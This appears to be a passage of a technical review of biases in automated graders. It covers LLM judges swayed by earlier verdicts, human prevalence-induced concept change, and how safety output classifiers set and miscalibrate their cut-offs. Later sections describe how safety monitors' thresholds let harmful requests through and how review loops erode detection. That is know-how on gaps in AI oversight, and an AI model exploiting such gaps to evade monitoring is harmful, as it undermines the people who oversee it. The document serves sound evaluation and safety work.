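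In an accurate record, each decision matches the facts of its case. DeepSeek approved 44.1% of requests after three correctly approved near-copies, compared with 28.7% after three correctly denied ones. The net effect is drift toward the majority decision, but it is much smaller than the effect of the labels alone.

The facts may outweigh the labels when the past cases are less similar to the request. With near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the labels moved approval by only 9.0 points, with a 95% interval that reached zero, while the facts moved it by 22.3 points the other way. If the two effects add, as they roughly did for the request's own near-copies, approval would be about 13 points lower after accurately recorded approvals than after accurately recorded denials, which would be drift toward the minority. Yao and colleagues came closer to testing this in an ordinary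 conversation, where DeepSeek decided three clear cases and then a borderline one. Approval was 9.4 points lower after approvable cases than after deniable ones, but the interval ran from 26.8 points lower to 5.4 points higher.

When the cases came from another request, the label effect was 11.5 points on requests selected as borderline and 4.0 points on others, most of which DeepSeek had always approved or always denied. An average over all of a grader's work could therefore hide most of the effect.

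### A score from an earlier round

A prompt can also contain an earlier verdict on the same item. In a revision loop, a judge scores a draft, another model rewrites it, and the judge's next prompt may include the old score. Accepted drafts leave the loop, so any old score in the prompt is a failing score.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested eight judges on 20 fixed texts with a scale from 0 to 5 and a pass mark of 4. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a prior score, drawn at random from below the pass mark. Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores in this condition. Scores fell by 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.03 for Llama-3.3-70B. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points for Claude and 14 for GPT-4.1.

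In the clearest case, the value of the prior score hardly mattered. On a creative writing task, GPT-4.1 gave the digit 5 a probability of 0.93 without the extra information and almost zero with it, whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. The judge seems to have responded to the earlier failing verdict rather than to how low the score was. The word "revision" and the attempt number may also have contributed. In the same task, describing the text as a revision without giving a prior score lowered the average score from 5.00 to 4.80, and the full information lowered it to 4.36. No prior score was above the pass mark, so the experiment cannot show whether a high one would make a judge more lenient.

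Wrong verdicts can survive a second check for the same reason. GPT-4.1 re-examined 222 business messages that an earlier classifier had labeled wrongly. It corrected 21.6% of the labels when it could not see them and 11.3% when it could. On 219 messages that the classifier had labeled correctly, showing GPT-4.1 a deliberately wrong label lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. An instruction to disregard such information prevented this loss, but it did not reduce the effect on numerical scores in a separate test with one summary. Asking for step-by-step analysis increased that effect from 0.43 to 0.63 points.

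A score attached to a reference answer can have a similar effect. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) began *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* after they added one example of a 4-point response to a judge's prompt and saw the scores of unrelated responses shift. They then gave five judges a reference answer to each question, marked with a score from 1 to 5. References scored 1 to 4 pulled the judges toward the same score, especially DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen models. A reference scored 5 did not pull scores disproportionately and gave the best agreement with human scores, perhaps because it can serve as an answer key. It still changed between 35% and 49% of scores compared with a prompt that had no reference, so developers should not compare scores from the two kinds of prompt.

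### Long sessions and a disputed direction

Judging many items in one conversation avoids repeating the instructions, but the earlier verdicts then stay in the prompt for each later item. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, tested 12 models with 84,088 calls. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for use, whether a comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. Each of the 63 test items appeared alone or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions with accurate answers. Those answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split.

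The average shift was −0.054, or about five percentage points. It was larger on items where the model's answers varied without a history. In standardized units, the effect was −0.36 on the most uncertain items and −0.15 on those where the model always gave the same answer. The gap was wider in percentage points, at 13.5 against 4.1. In 15.3% of the combinations tested, the model's most frequent verdict on an item with a history differed from its verdict without one. The largest models also shifted, although the standardized effect for GPT-5.2 was about half that for the much smaller GPT-4.1 Nano.

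The direction of the shift is harder to establish. Temkit's summary describes a shift toward "no". According to the paper's equation, however, each score is the increase in the share of a target answer compared with no history. The target is "yes" after a mostly-yes history and "no" after the other two. A negative score after a mostly-no history therefore means *fewer* "no" answers. The two readings give opposite results for two of the three histories:

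| Earlier answers | Change in "yes" according to the equation | Change in "yes" according to the summary |
|---|---|---|
| 90% "no" | +11.3 points | −11.3 points |
| Half and half | +10.1 points | −10.1 points |
| 90% "yes" | +5.3 points | +5.3 points |

Several details in the paper support the equation. An appendix lists five comments that GPT-4.1 Nano called inappropriate in all ten tries without a history and appropriate in all ten after a history of mostly-no answers. Each scores −1.00, as the equation requires. A separate test measured the probability that an answer about code would begin with "Yes". Without a history, this probability was 0.13 for GPT-4.1 Nano and 0.14 for Llama 3.2 3B, and both mostly-no and mostly-yes histories raised it.

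The sizes of the scores also rule out the summary's reading for these two models on code. After 50 balanced questions, their scores on the same items were −0.30 and −0.45. A "yes" probability that starts at 0.13 or 0.14 cannot fall by that much, so the shifts must have been toward "yes".

Temkit reports that an early version of the software that read the answers missed some "yes" answers, particularly in the calls without a history, and that correcting this made the effects larger. This fits the summary better than the equation. If histories increase the share of "yes" answers, finding more of them in the calls without a history should have made the effects smaller. The equation is probably right, but the paper does not establish the direction of the effect for all 12 models. Someone should be able to check it using the published responses.

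Which kind of drift the study supports depends on whether the equation or the summary is right. If the equation is right, the models answered "yes" 6 points less often after mostly-yes histories than after mostly-no ones, which is drift toward the minority answer. That would fit an effect from the facts of past cases, since code may look better after a series of badly flawed programs. If the summary is right, they answered "yes" 16.6 points more often after mostly-yes histories, which is drift toward the majority answer. Under the equation, the average of five points is also misleading because it combines changes in "no" with changes in "yes". The average increase in "yes" would be about 9 points.

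Under either reading, a balanced history had almost the same effect as a mostly-no history, so much of the shift came from simply having earlier judgments in the conversation. Ordinary factual questions in place of the judgments had a much smaller effect in the two models that Temkit tested this way. The similarity between balanced and mostly-no histories also weakens another finding in the paper, that the position of one-sided answers does not matter. With five mostly-no turns at the start, at the end or spread through a 50-turn conversation, GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B had average scores of −0.36, −0.39 and −0.38. But balanced histories had already produced scores of −0.30 and −0.45, so the mostly-no turns added little effect that their position could change.

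On average, the shift did not grow between 5 and 50 turns, which Temkit takes as evidence against gradual Bayesian updating. This evidence is weak for longer histories, because Laplace's rule also predicts little growth. Under that rule, the odds of another acceptance would be 5 to 1 after nine acceptances in ten and only 7.7 to 1 after 45 in 50. In the test of first-word probabilities, however, the effect on Llama 3.2 3B grew by 0.04 after mostly-no histories and 0.13 after mostly-yes ones.

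The size of the effect is also uncertain because the software could not read a clear yes or no in 7.1% of responses. Depending on what those responses would have been, the standardized effect of −0.17 could be anywhere from −0.03 to −0.32. One model, Qwen3 4B, shifted significantly in the opposite direction from most of the others.

### Removing the skew from the prompt

The simplest way to keep earlier verdicts from biasing the judge is to judge each item in a new conversation. This works whichever direction the bias would take, because the judge never sees the earlier verdicts. It costs more, so Temkit suggests prioritizing items on which the judge's first-word probabilities are close. Developers should also remove old scores and attempt numbers from the prompt when the judge doesn't need them.

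Mixing good and bad items in a shared conversation is less reliable than judging each item in a fresh one. Temkit had three models judge 21 items in a row, with each model's earlier answers kept in the conversation. When the good items came first and the bad ones last, the share of "no" answers rose steadily, as it would have without any bias. When good and bad items alternated, there was no trend, but the average verdict differed from that in fresh conversations by more than it did in the sorted order.

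Systems that need past cases can check the recorded decisions before using them. In one experiment, Yao and colleagues randomly reversed a quarter of the labels in a store of cases, which shifted DeepSeek's decisions 18.3 points toward the false labels. When a model decided the retrieved cases again from their facts and replaced the labels, the remaining shift was small. The verifying models also made errors, and on a stricter measure that counted these, the reduction fell short of the researchers' 70% target. Verification also doesn't remove the influence of the cases' facts, which stay in the prompt.

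For marked examples, the main remedy is to use equal numbers of each verdict. Developers often choose examples of good work, which is the kind of skew that made the judge in the video experiment more lenient. They should also vary the order, because a balanced set that ends with two rejections can still push a judge toward rejecting. Even with balanced examples, the video judge disagreed with people on more than a third of NExT-QA answers.

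More detailed instructions can also change a judge's standard. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models mark 600 answers to difficult questions. With a minimal prompt, 81.3% of the judges' errors were wrong acceptances. With detailed rules and more examples, the share was 52.4%, while accuracy hardly changed. A typical judge made only about 21 errors, so the change amounts to about six fewer wrong acceptances in 600 answers. The choice of model made a larger difference than the prompt. A developer who rebalances the examples and rewrites the rules at the same time will not know which one changed the judge's standard.

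Finally, developers can repeat an evaluation with several sets of examples and report the average and the spread. In the video experiment, one set with a single example appeared to improve accuracy on NExT-QA by 16.1 points over a prompt without examples, but the average gain over five sets was 5.9 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Ahmad and colleagues recommend at least four sets. Results for single-example sets had a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so an average over four sets would still have a standard error of 3.4 points. For sets of four examples, excluding the mostly-Yes one, the standard deviation was 2.0 points, so the standard error over four sets would be about 1 point.

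## Whether rare faults make a grader stricter

Training that minimizes errors tends to push a grader toward the common verdict, but people sometimes shift toward the rare one. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues found in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018) that when examples of something became rare, people began to count borderline cases as examples of it.

### Blue dots, threatening faces and unethical proposals

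In the simplest of the seven experiments, 21 students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue. They pressed a key to say whether each dot was blue and got no feedback. For one group, half of the dots came from the blue side of the range throughout. For the other, the blue share was 50% for the first 200 dots, then fell in steps to 40%, 28%, 16% and finally 6%, where it stayed for the last 650 dots. The group with the stable mix judged each shade the same way at the end as at the start. By the end, the group with the falling blue share was calling some dots blue that it had earlier called not blue.

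The effect persisted among students who knew in advance that blue dots would become less common, students who were asked to answer consistently, and students who were both asked and offered $10 if they were among the five most consistent. The statistical model's estimate of the shift, relative to a stable group, was 22.0 with no special instructions, 27.8 with the request, and 15.3 with the request and the prize. The prize may have weakened the effect, but it did not remove it. A sudden drop in the share of blue dots from 50% to 6% had about the same effect as a gradual one. When the share rose from 6% to 50%, students became less willing to call a dot blue.

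Levari and colleagues then tested more complex concepts. In one experiment, 48 students began to see more of the ambiguous faces as threats when the share of threatening faces fell from half to 6%. In another, 84 students acted as members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it relieves itching. As clearly unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4%, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. This experiment is the closest to grading text because the students had to apply a loosely defined standard to written material.

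### Why a standard might widen

One explanation is the psychologist Allen Parducci's *range-frequency theory*. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) describes it as combining an item's position between the lowest and highest values seen with its rank among the other items.

Suppose a person sees eleven dots whose blueness runs from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. The person averages the two comparisons and calls a dot blue if the result is above 0.5. In a second set, where blue is rare, ten dots run from 0 to 45 in steps of 5 and the only blue dot is at 100.

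| Blueness of the dot | Position in the range | Share of other dots that are less blue, even mix | Average, even mix | Share of other dots that are less blue, blue rare | Average, blue rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The dot at 40 has become "blue" because it is now bluer than eight of the ten others. The clearly purple dot at 20 is still not blue. The theory also implies that making the one blue dot bluer would cancel the effect. If that dot were at 300 instead of 100, the dot at 40 would be much lower in the range, its average would fall to 0.47, and it would no longer count as blue. Albrecht and Spektor report that Levari tested this in 2022 and found that stretching the range of the rare category reduced or eliminated the shift.

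Another explanation, from a re-analysis of the original experiments, traces the shift to *sequential effects*, in which the preceding items and the person's own preceding answers influence the next judgment. This doesn't require people to remember the whole set. Sequential effects occur even when the mix is constant, and their size in people who saw a stable mix could be used to predict how far other people's standards would move when the mix changed.

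Suppose that, through a contrast effect, seeing a purple dot adds 0.5 to the log-odds of calling the next dot blue, and seeing a blue dot subtracts 0.5. Suppose also that people tend to repeat themselves, so answering "blue" adds 0.2 and answering "not blue" subtracts 0.2. The net effect is then +0.3 after a purple dot called "not blue" and −0.3 after a blue dot called "blue". With an even mix of dots, these effects cancel on average. When 94% of dots are purple, they average about +0.26, which would raise the probability of calling an even-odds dot blue from 50% to about 57%. If the tendency to repeat were stronger than the contrast effect, the drift would go toward the majority answer instead.

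*Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults* provides some support for this account. Older adults' standards shifted less than younger adults' for both colors and ethical judgments, and in a computational model, part of the difference came from older adults repeating their answers more. But the explanations are hard to separate. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* (2025) reports that range-frequency theory and a model in which people keep readjusting their cut-off both predict the size and time course of the color effect.

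### Feedback reverses the direction

People also drift toward the majority, and this effect is better established. In visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in a bag, they miss targets more often when targets are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, so people needed more evidence before reporting a target. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not change reliably. The smaller studies found larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average. The shift was larger when people learned after each trial whether they had been right.

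Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, tested the role of feedback in judging simple categories like those in the dot experiments. According to Wolfe's summary in *How one block of trials influences the next* (2022), people reliably became more reluctant to report the rare category when they got feedback after each answer. Without feedback they tended to widen the category, though less reliably.

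Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, suggest why. Someone who keeps answering "no" could conclude either that targets are rare or that they are answering "no" too often. Feedback resolves this by confirming that nearly all of the "no" answers were right. Without it, a person may begin to doubt their standard and relax it. Telling people the base rate can have the same effect. Levari and colleagues warned students that blue dots would become less common but did not say how rare they would be, which may be why the warning did not help.

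Widening also seems to depend on how vague the category is. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe describe it as robust for colors and sounds when people have no feedback, no knowledge of the base rate and no clear reference standard. When people decided whether two photographs showed the same person, a question with a definite answer, one experiment found a shift toward the rare verdict, another found a small shift and a third found none. A grader applying a rule such as "reject any answer with the wrong year" would then be less at risk than one deciding whether an answer is helpful.

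Judgments of body size are another mixed case. *Changes in the Prevalence of Thin Bodies Bias Young Women's Judgments* (Devine, Germain and colleagues, 2022) found that 419 young women became more likely to call an ordinary female body overweight as thin bodies became more common. *Changes in the Prevalence of Muscular, but Not Thin, Bodies*, also by Devine, Germain and colleagues, found that young men's judgments shifted when muscular bodies became more common, but not when thin ones did. Albrecht and Spektor therefore oversimplify when they cite men's bodies as a case where the effect fails. If the effect were a purely automatic response to the mix of bodies, it should not depend on which trait became common.

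The result for women is also less secure than it first appeared. In 2024 Clearer Thinking, which repeats published psychology experiments, reran the women's study with 201 participants and found no significant effect (p = 0.26). The estimated effect was in the same direction as the original but about a seventh of the size.

Clearer Thinking attributes the result to the experiment's design. The bodies that people found most ambiguous had a body mass index of roughly 23 to 32, but the experiment counted everything above 19.8 as overweight and made those images rare. Only 5 of the 30 overweight images fell in the ambiguous range. If the program drew images evenly, each woman saw four or five of the ambiguous ones in the last 450 trials. A test of an automated grader could fail in the same way if making faulty outputs rarer also removed most of the borderline ones.

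### A small network that did not widen its category

Supervised training resembles the condition with feedback because every training example comes with the right answer, so even the human evidence gives little reason to expect a grader trained on correct labels to drift toward the minority. Albrecht and Spektor tested this with a *long short-term memory* network (LSTM) that had a single hidden unit. An LSTM reads items in order and carries information forward from earlier ones.

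The network read sequences of five numbers between 0 and 1 and learned to label the last one. The labels followed a steep logistic curve centered on 0.5, so numbers well above 0.5 got the label 1 and numbers well below it got 0. The numbers were spread evenly in the first half of the 1,000 training examples, but only 10% were above 0.5 in the second half.

On a test set with the skewed mix, the network found about 98 of the 161 rare items (a recall of 0.61) and wrongly labeled only one other item as rare (a precision of 0.99). A network that widened the rare category as people do would have found nearly all of the rare items and added many false ones. Albrecht and Spektor conclude that the network was biased toward the majority.

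The low recall may come from randomness in the test labels rather than a shift in the cut-off. The design would put about 100 of the 999 test numbers above 0.5, and the network labeled about 99 as rare. The count of 161 numbers with the rare label makes sense if the program drew each label at random using the probability from the logistic curve. About 7% of the numbers below 0.5 would then have the rare label, bringing the total to about 155. A network with its cut-off still at exactly 0.5 would have a recall of 0.60, almost the same as the reported figure. Its precision would be about 0.93, though, so this explanation does not fit perfectly, and a small shift toward the majority remains possible.

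On either reading, the network did not widen the rare category, but doing so would not have improved its labels. The labeling rule stayed the same throughout and depended only on the current number. This is covariate shift, so an ideal model would keep its cut-off where it was. Comparing a number with earlier ones could only have made the network's labels worse.

The fixed labeling rule is probably a more serious limitation than the network's small size, because Albrecht and Spektor got similar results with more hidden units and longer sequences. The experiment shows that a memory of earlier items does not by itself produce the human effect, even when the mix of items changes during training. It provides little evidence about a language model that has learned from human writing and grades several outputs in one prompt.

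### Language models that score in batches

In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested such models for threshold priming, the tendency to give lower scores after good items. The models rated how relevant passages of text were to a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3. Each batch ended with four or eight passages that human assessors had rated 2. These same passages followed passages rated 3 in one version of the batch and passages rated 0 in the other. The experiment used ten queries, with 20 trials for each.

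The table shows how much lower the models scored the final passages after highly relevant passages than after irrelevant ones, averaged over the ten queries.

| Model | 4 earlier passages, 4 final | 4 earlier, 8 final | 8 earlier, 8 final |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| LLaMa2-13B | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| LLaMa2-70B | 0.39 | 0.02 | −0.05 |

The two GPT models became clearly stricter after good passages, as expected if graders drift toward the minority. On a query about the life cycle of fleas, GPT-4o gave the same kind of passage an average of 2.1 after eight irrelevant passages and 1.0 after eight highly relevant ones. Chen, Liu and colleagues state in their abstract that the pattern held regardless of the model and combination, but LLaMa2-70B showed no significant difference in one setup and a slight reversal in another. The effect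 also varied by query. On one about Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation, GPT-4o scored the final passages slightly higher after relevant ones in two of the three setups.

Sequential effects could explain these differences. Each model scored the whole batch in one reply, so it had already written the earlier scores when it reached the final passages. A tendency to repeat those scores would have raised the later ones after a run of 3s. In the GPT models, contrast with the earlier passages must have outweighed any such tendency, while in LLaMa2-70B the two may have roughly canceled in the longer batches. Yao and colleagues found that the recorded decisions and the facts of past cases had similarly opposed effects, and Temkit's long conversations may also show contrast.

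Every batch in the experiment included earlier passages, so the results cannot show whether relevant passages made the models stricter or irrelevant ones made them more lenient. With eight earlier passages, GPT-4o's average rating was 1.29 after relevant passages and 2.06 after irrelevant ones. The human rating was 2, which suggests that most of the distortion occurred after relevant passages, unless GPT-4o is a stricter assessor than people are. The earlier passages in each batch were also all of one kind, and a stream of outputs in which one in ten is faulty would provide a weaker contrast.

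In a follow-up, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce threshold priming by telling models to imitate a personality type. They tested GPT-3.5 and two Llama 3 models on 49 queries in eight setups, and counted how often each personality reduced the gap between the two versions of a batch. A highly agreeable personality reduced the gap in all eight setups for both Llama models but in none for GPT-3.5. A personality low in neuroticism reduced it in six of the eight for every model.

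These counts are weak evidence for a remedy. If a personality had no effect, the gap would still shrink by chance in about four of eight setups. If the setups were also independent, it would shrink in six or more about one time in seven. Chen, Fang and colleagues did not check accuracy, and a personality could eliminate the gap by making a model give every passage the same score, which would make the scores useless. They also do not report the size of the priming effect. They measured the absolute difference between the scores, so the follow-up does not show whether newer models become stricter or more lenient after good passages.

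### How a grader could acquire the drift

If a grader scores each output in a fresh prompt and its weights are fixed, recent outputs cannot affect its standard. Rare faults can make a grader stricter only if its scoring depends on other outputs, or if someone retrains it on labels that have become stricter.

Scoring in batches creates the first kind of dependence. Processing the scores afterward can create it too, as when a reward model's scores are rescaled using the current policy's outputs. A simpler case is a rule that flags the worst 10% of outputs each week, which uses only the ranking part of range-frequency theory. Once only 5% of outputs are faulty, at least half of the flags must fall on acceptable outputs, even though the underlying scores have not changed.

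Inherited drift would begin with the people who label the training data. Suppose annotators accept 45 of every 100 vague history answers when half of all the answers they see are good. Later, most questions are easy, 90% of answers are good, and the annotators accept only 30 of every 100 vague ones. A grader that reproduces the frequencies in the new labels will lower its estimate of the probability that a vague answer is acceptable from 0.45 to 0.30.

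The result also depends on how the sample became skewed. If the developers instead reached 90% by discarding eight of every nine rejected answers after labeling, the ninefold rise in the odds of acceptance would more than offset the annotators' new strictness. The grader would give a vague answer a probability of 0.79, compared with the original 0.45. The annotators would have to accept only about 8 of every 100 vague answers to cancel the effect of the discarding. Inherited drift toward the minority is therefore most likely to show when the skew comes from the mix of inputs rather than from selection by outcome.

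Chen, Liu and colleagues describe a 2013 study by Scholer and others in which human relevance assessors gave later documents higher scores if the earlier ones had been poor. Search systems are often trained on assessors' ratings, so a model could learn this kind of shift.

Wolfe's study is closer to the conditions of commercial labeling. On an app where people compete to label medical images, 803 users sorted pictures of skin into melanomas and harmless moles. Melanomas made up either half or a fifth of each block of 80 images. Without feedback, the criterion for calling an image a melanoma was 0.34 when half the images were melanomas and 0.31 when a fifth were. This drop is in the direction Levari and colleagues would predict, but it was not statistically significant. It is also tiny, and would raise the chance of the melanoma label from 50% to about 51% for an image exactly at the cut-off.

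With feedback, the labelers became clearly more reluctant to report melanomas when melanomas were rare, and they stayed that way in the next block even if it had a different proportion of melanomas and no feedback. The length of the gap between blocks, which could be a day or more, made no significant difference. Blocks without feedback had no reliable effect on the next block. In the blood-cell experiment by Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, novices who had just received feedback on a set in which few images showed diseased cells remained reluctant to report them through the next 120 images, half of which showed diseased cells.

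A company that trains annotators with feedback on mostly acceptable outputs may therefore teach them to overlook faults later, which would be drift toward the majority. The opposite drift, toward strictness, would be more likely among annotators or content moderators who apply a vague standard, seldom learn whether they were right, and don't know how common violations are. In either case, testing the grader against new labels from the same people could miss the change, because those labels would have shifted in the same direction.

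## Output classifiers and thresholds set on few positives

Harmful outputs are rare in real use, so developers collect or write examples of them and train a classifier on a mix in which harm is much more common than in the traffic it will screen. In this section, "positive" means harmful, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless outputs that the classifier flags.

### From training mix to cut-off

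The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a *guard model*, a language model fine-tuned to label prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. Its training set has more than 1.19 million examples. Chat models with safety training rarely produce harmful text, so the team generated the harmful responses with base models, which lack that training. Several Qwen models then voted on the labels.

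In preliminary experiments, doubling the safe examples in a training set that was half safe and half unsafe made the guard more permissive. Some borderline test items changed from unsafe to safe, which is drift toward the majority label. Under the prior-odds formula, doubling the safe examples should halve the odds of "unsafe", which would change the verdict on items that the balanced guard gave a 0.50 to 0.67 probability of being unsafe. The report does not give the number of items that changed.

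The team used this effect by training a strict and a loose version on different mixes and labeling an item "controversial" when their verdicts conflicted. But the report says here that the *strict* version had the extra safe examples, which would mean drift toward the minority. The two names were probably swapped, since the report's earlier account describes an observed result and agrees with the theory.

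After training, developers have to choose a cut-off. They can choose one that catches a given share of known harmful examples, gives the best F1 on a labeled set, or flags no more than a given share of harmless examples.

### Nine caught out of ten

If developers calibrate on ten harmful outputs and choose a cut-off that catches nine, the 95% interval for the classifier's true sensitivity runs from about 56% to nearly 100%. A classifier with a sensitivity of 56% would catch nine or more out of ten only about one time in forty, and one with a sensitivity of 99.75% would miss at least one about as rarely. With 90 caught out of 100, the interval would run from 82% to 95%, and with 900 out of 1,000, from 88% to 92%.

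The 90% figure is also somewhat too high, because the developers chose the cut-off using the same ten outputs. A cut-off set exactly at the ninth-highest score will catch, on average, 9/11 (about 82%) of new harmful outputs.

If the scores of harmful outputs follow a normal curve, a sensitivity between 56% and nearly 100% means the cut-off could lie anywhere in a range 2.7 standard deviations wide. In the earlier two-curve example, training on data that was 90% acceptable moved the cut-off by only 1.1 standard deviations. Two cut-offs fitted to different sets of ten harmful outputs could easily differ by more than that, in either direction, even if the classifier had not drifted.

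In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) set a separate threshold for each of a Polish safety classifier's five categories. Their benchmark has 520 texts, of which only 18 are sexual and 4 are vulgar. They fitted the thresholds on a third of the benchmark, which would include only one or two vulgar texts if the split was proportional. On the remaining texts, the average F1 over the five categories was 0.699, with a 95% interval from 0.493 to 0.797.

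The benchmark also had little harmless text, since 505 of the 520 items counted as criminal. Flagging everything as crime gives an F1 of 0.985 for that category on this set, so maximizing F1 barely penalizes false alarms. The fitted cut-off for crime fell to a probability of 0.025, while typical harmless text scored about 0.30, and the classifier flagged every harmless text as crime.

Górski and colleagues recalibrated the same network on a set with far more harmless text, about 39% of the total. The cut-off for crime rose to 0.20, and the classifier flagged 5.5% of harmless texts. Its average F1 on the original benchmark fell from 0.700 to 0.496. The network's weights did not change, so the calibration set alone shifted the classifier's decisions toward the verdict that was common in that set. The true rate of false flags may be higher than 5.5%, because the harmless texts came from the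 same sources as the training data and a few of the texts in that set also appeared in training.

### Cut-offs set on harmless text alone

Harmless text is plentiful, so many developers set a limit on false alarms instead. They score a collection of harmless items and place the cut-off so that, for example, 1% of them exceed it. *ConformalGuard* (2026) applies a method of this kind to phishing emails. It states that the method controls how often legitimate messages trigger an action, provided new messages resemble those in the calibration set, but guarantees nothing about the share of phishing it catches.

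A threshold set to meet a small false-alarm budget also depends on few items. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) used 200 harmless prompts and a 5% budget, so only about ten prompts scored above the threshold. By chance alone, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 9%.

The choice of harmless prompts matters too. With a cut-off set on Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, the detector stayed close to its 5% budget on other Dolly prompts but exceeded it on prompts from real users, which tended to score higher. Cut-offs transferred better between two collections of real prompts, though still imperfectly. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) found that cut-offs that flagged 1% of harmless prompts from one such collection, WildChat, flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of those from another, LMSYS-Chat. Raising the cut-offs to flag only 1% of the LMSYS-Chat prompts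 made one monitor let through 270 of 344 test requests, up from 162.

As with reward models, retraining can change the scale of a classifier's scores. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, converts each new version's scores so that a given score always corresponds to the same false-alarm rate. On held-out data, the rate was within 2.3% (relative) of its target for targets from 0.1% to 10%. Users can then keep their cut-offs after an update, but the share of harm detected can still change because the new version may be better or worse at detecting it.

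### One harmful output in a thousand

Suppose one output in 1,000 is harmful and a classifier has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate. Out of 100,000 outputs, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of its 1,089 flags, or about 8%, are correct.

Benchmarks rarely reveal this, because harmful items are common in them. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, on 5,761 harmful and 600 harmless items. The model flagged 73.6% of the harmful items and 4.8% of the harmless ones, and 99.3% of the items it flagged were harmful. The table shows how this precision would change with the base rate if both rates stayed the same.

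| Share of outputs that are harmful | Precision with 90% sensitivity and 1% false alarms | Precision of Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 90.6% (the benchmark) | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| 50% | 98.9% | 93.8% |
| 1% | 47.6% | 13.3% |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 1.5% |

A team that sees twelve flags for every real case may raise the cut-off. If the scores of harmful and harmless outputs each follow a normal curve, the classifier with 90% sensitivity has a d' of 3.6. Raising its cut-off until half of its flags are right would lower its sensitivity to about 65%. The cut-off that makes the fewest mistakes on this traffic would catch only 46% of harmful outputs. A team that cares more about missed harm than about false alarms has to accept low precision or build a classifier that better separates harmful outputs from harmless ones.

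Developers reporting on live traffic mostly give the share of it that they refuse. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that its classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations. That is about 19 more refusals, so the true increase is plausibly between 0.2 and 0.6 points.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, ran a newer Anthropic system on production traffic throughout December 2025 without letting it affect users. It flagged 0.05% of queries. The new design may explain little of the drop from 0.38%, because the previous design refused only 0.073% of production traffic in the same paper. That design's cut-off had been set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. Another design with a cut-off set to the same WildChat rate refused 0.038% of production traffic, about half the previous design's rate.

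These figures limit how high the false-alarm rate can be, but they are not enough to work out how many flags were right. A system that flags 0.05% of queries has a false-alarm rate of at most about 0.05%. If one query in 10,000 were harmful, at most a fifth of the flags could be right, even if the system caught every harmful query.

### Reviewing only what was flagged

Many teams have people review flagged outputs and use their decisions to improve the classifier. These reviews measure precision but not sensitivity, because reviewers never see the harmful outputs that the classifier missed.

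*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) measured both on a social network whose posts come mostly from people, but whose moderation works in a similar way. The study's annotators agreed with the label on 83.7% of 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labeled as harmful. Among 1,000 random posts, they found 27 harmful ones, of which Bluesky had labeled only 6, or 22%. Seventeen of the 27 were of kinds that Bluesky mostly leaves to human moderators, who tend to see only reported posts. Its automated system caught 6 of the 10 it should have caught. Because these counts are small, the 95% interval for the 22% runs from 9% to 42%.

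Refitting a classifier's cut-off using only flagged outputs that have been reviewed can make the classifier more lenient with each refit. Suppose the first cut-off catches 90% of harmful outputs. For the next version, the team keeps the same scores but sets the cut-off to catch 90% of the known harmful outputs. These all scored above the old cut-off, because only flagged outputs were reviewed. The new cut-off therefore catches 90% of 90%, or 81%, of all harmful outputs. Later refits catch 73%, 66% and 59%, although the team measures 90% each time.

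Retraining the classifier on reviewed flags has a less predictable effect. The score depends only on the input, so selecting by score would not change an ideal model's judgments. But a real model has to extrapolate below the old threshold, where it has no training examples. If the team fills this gap by labeling every unflagged output harmless, the harmful outputs that the classifier missed will be mislabeled. Many of these will be borderline, so the errors are concentrated where the classifier is least certain.

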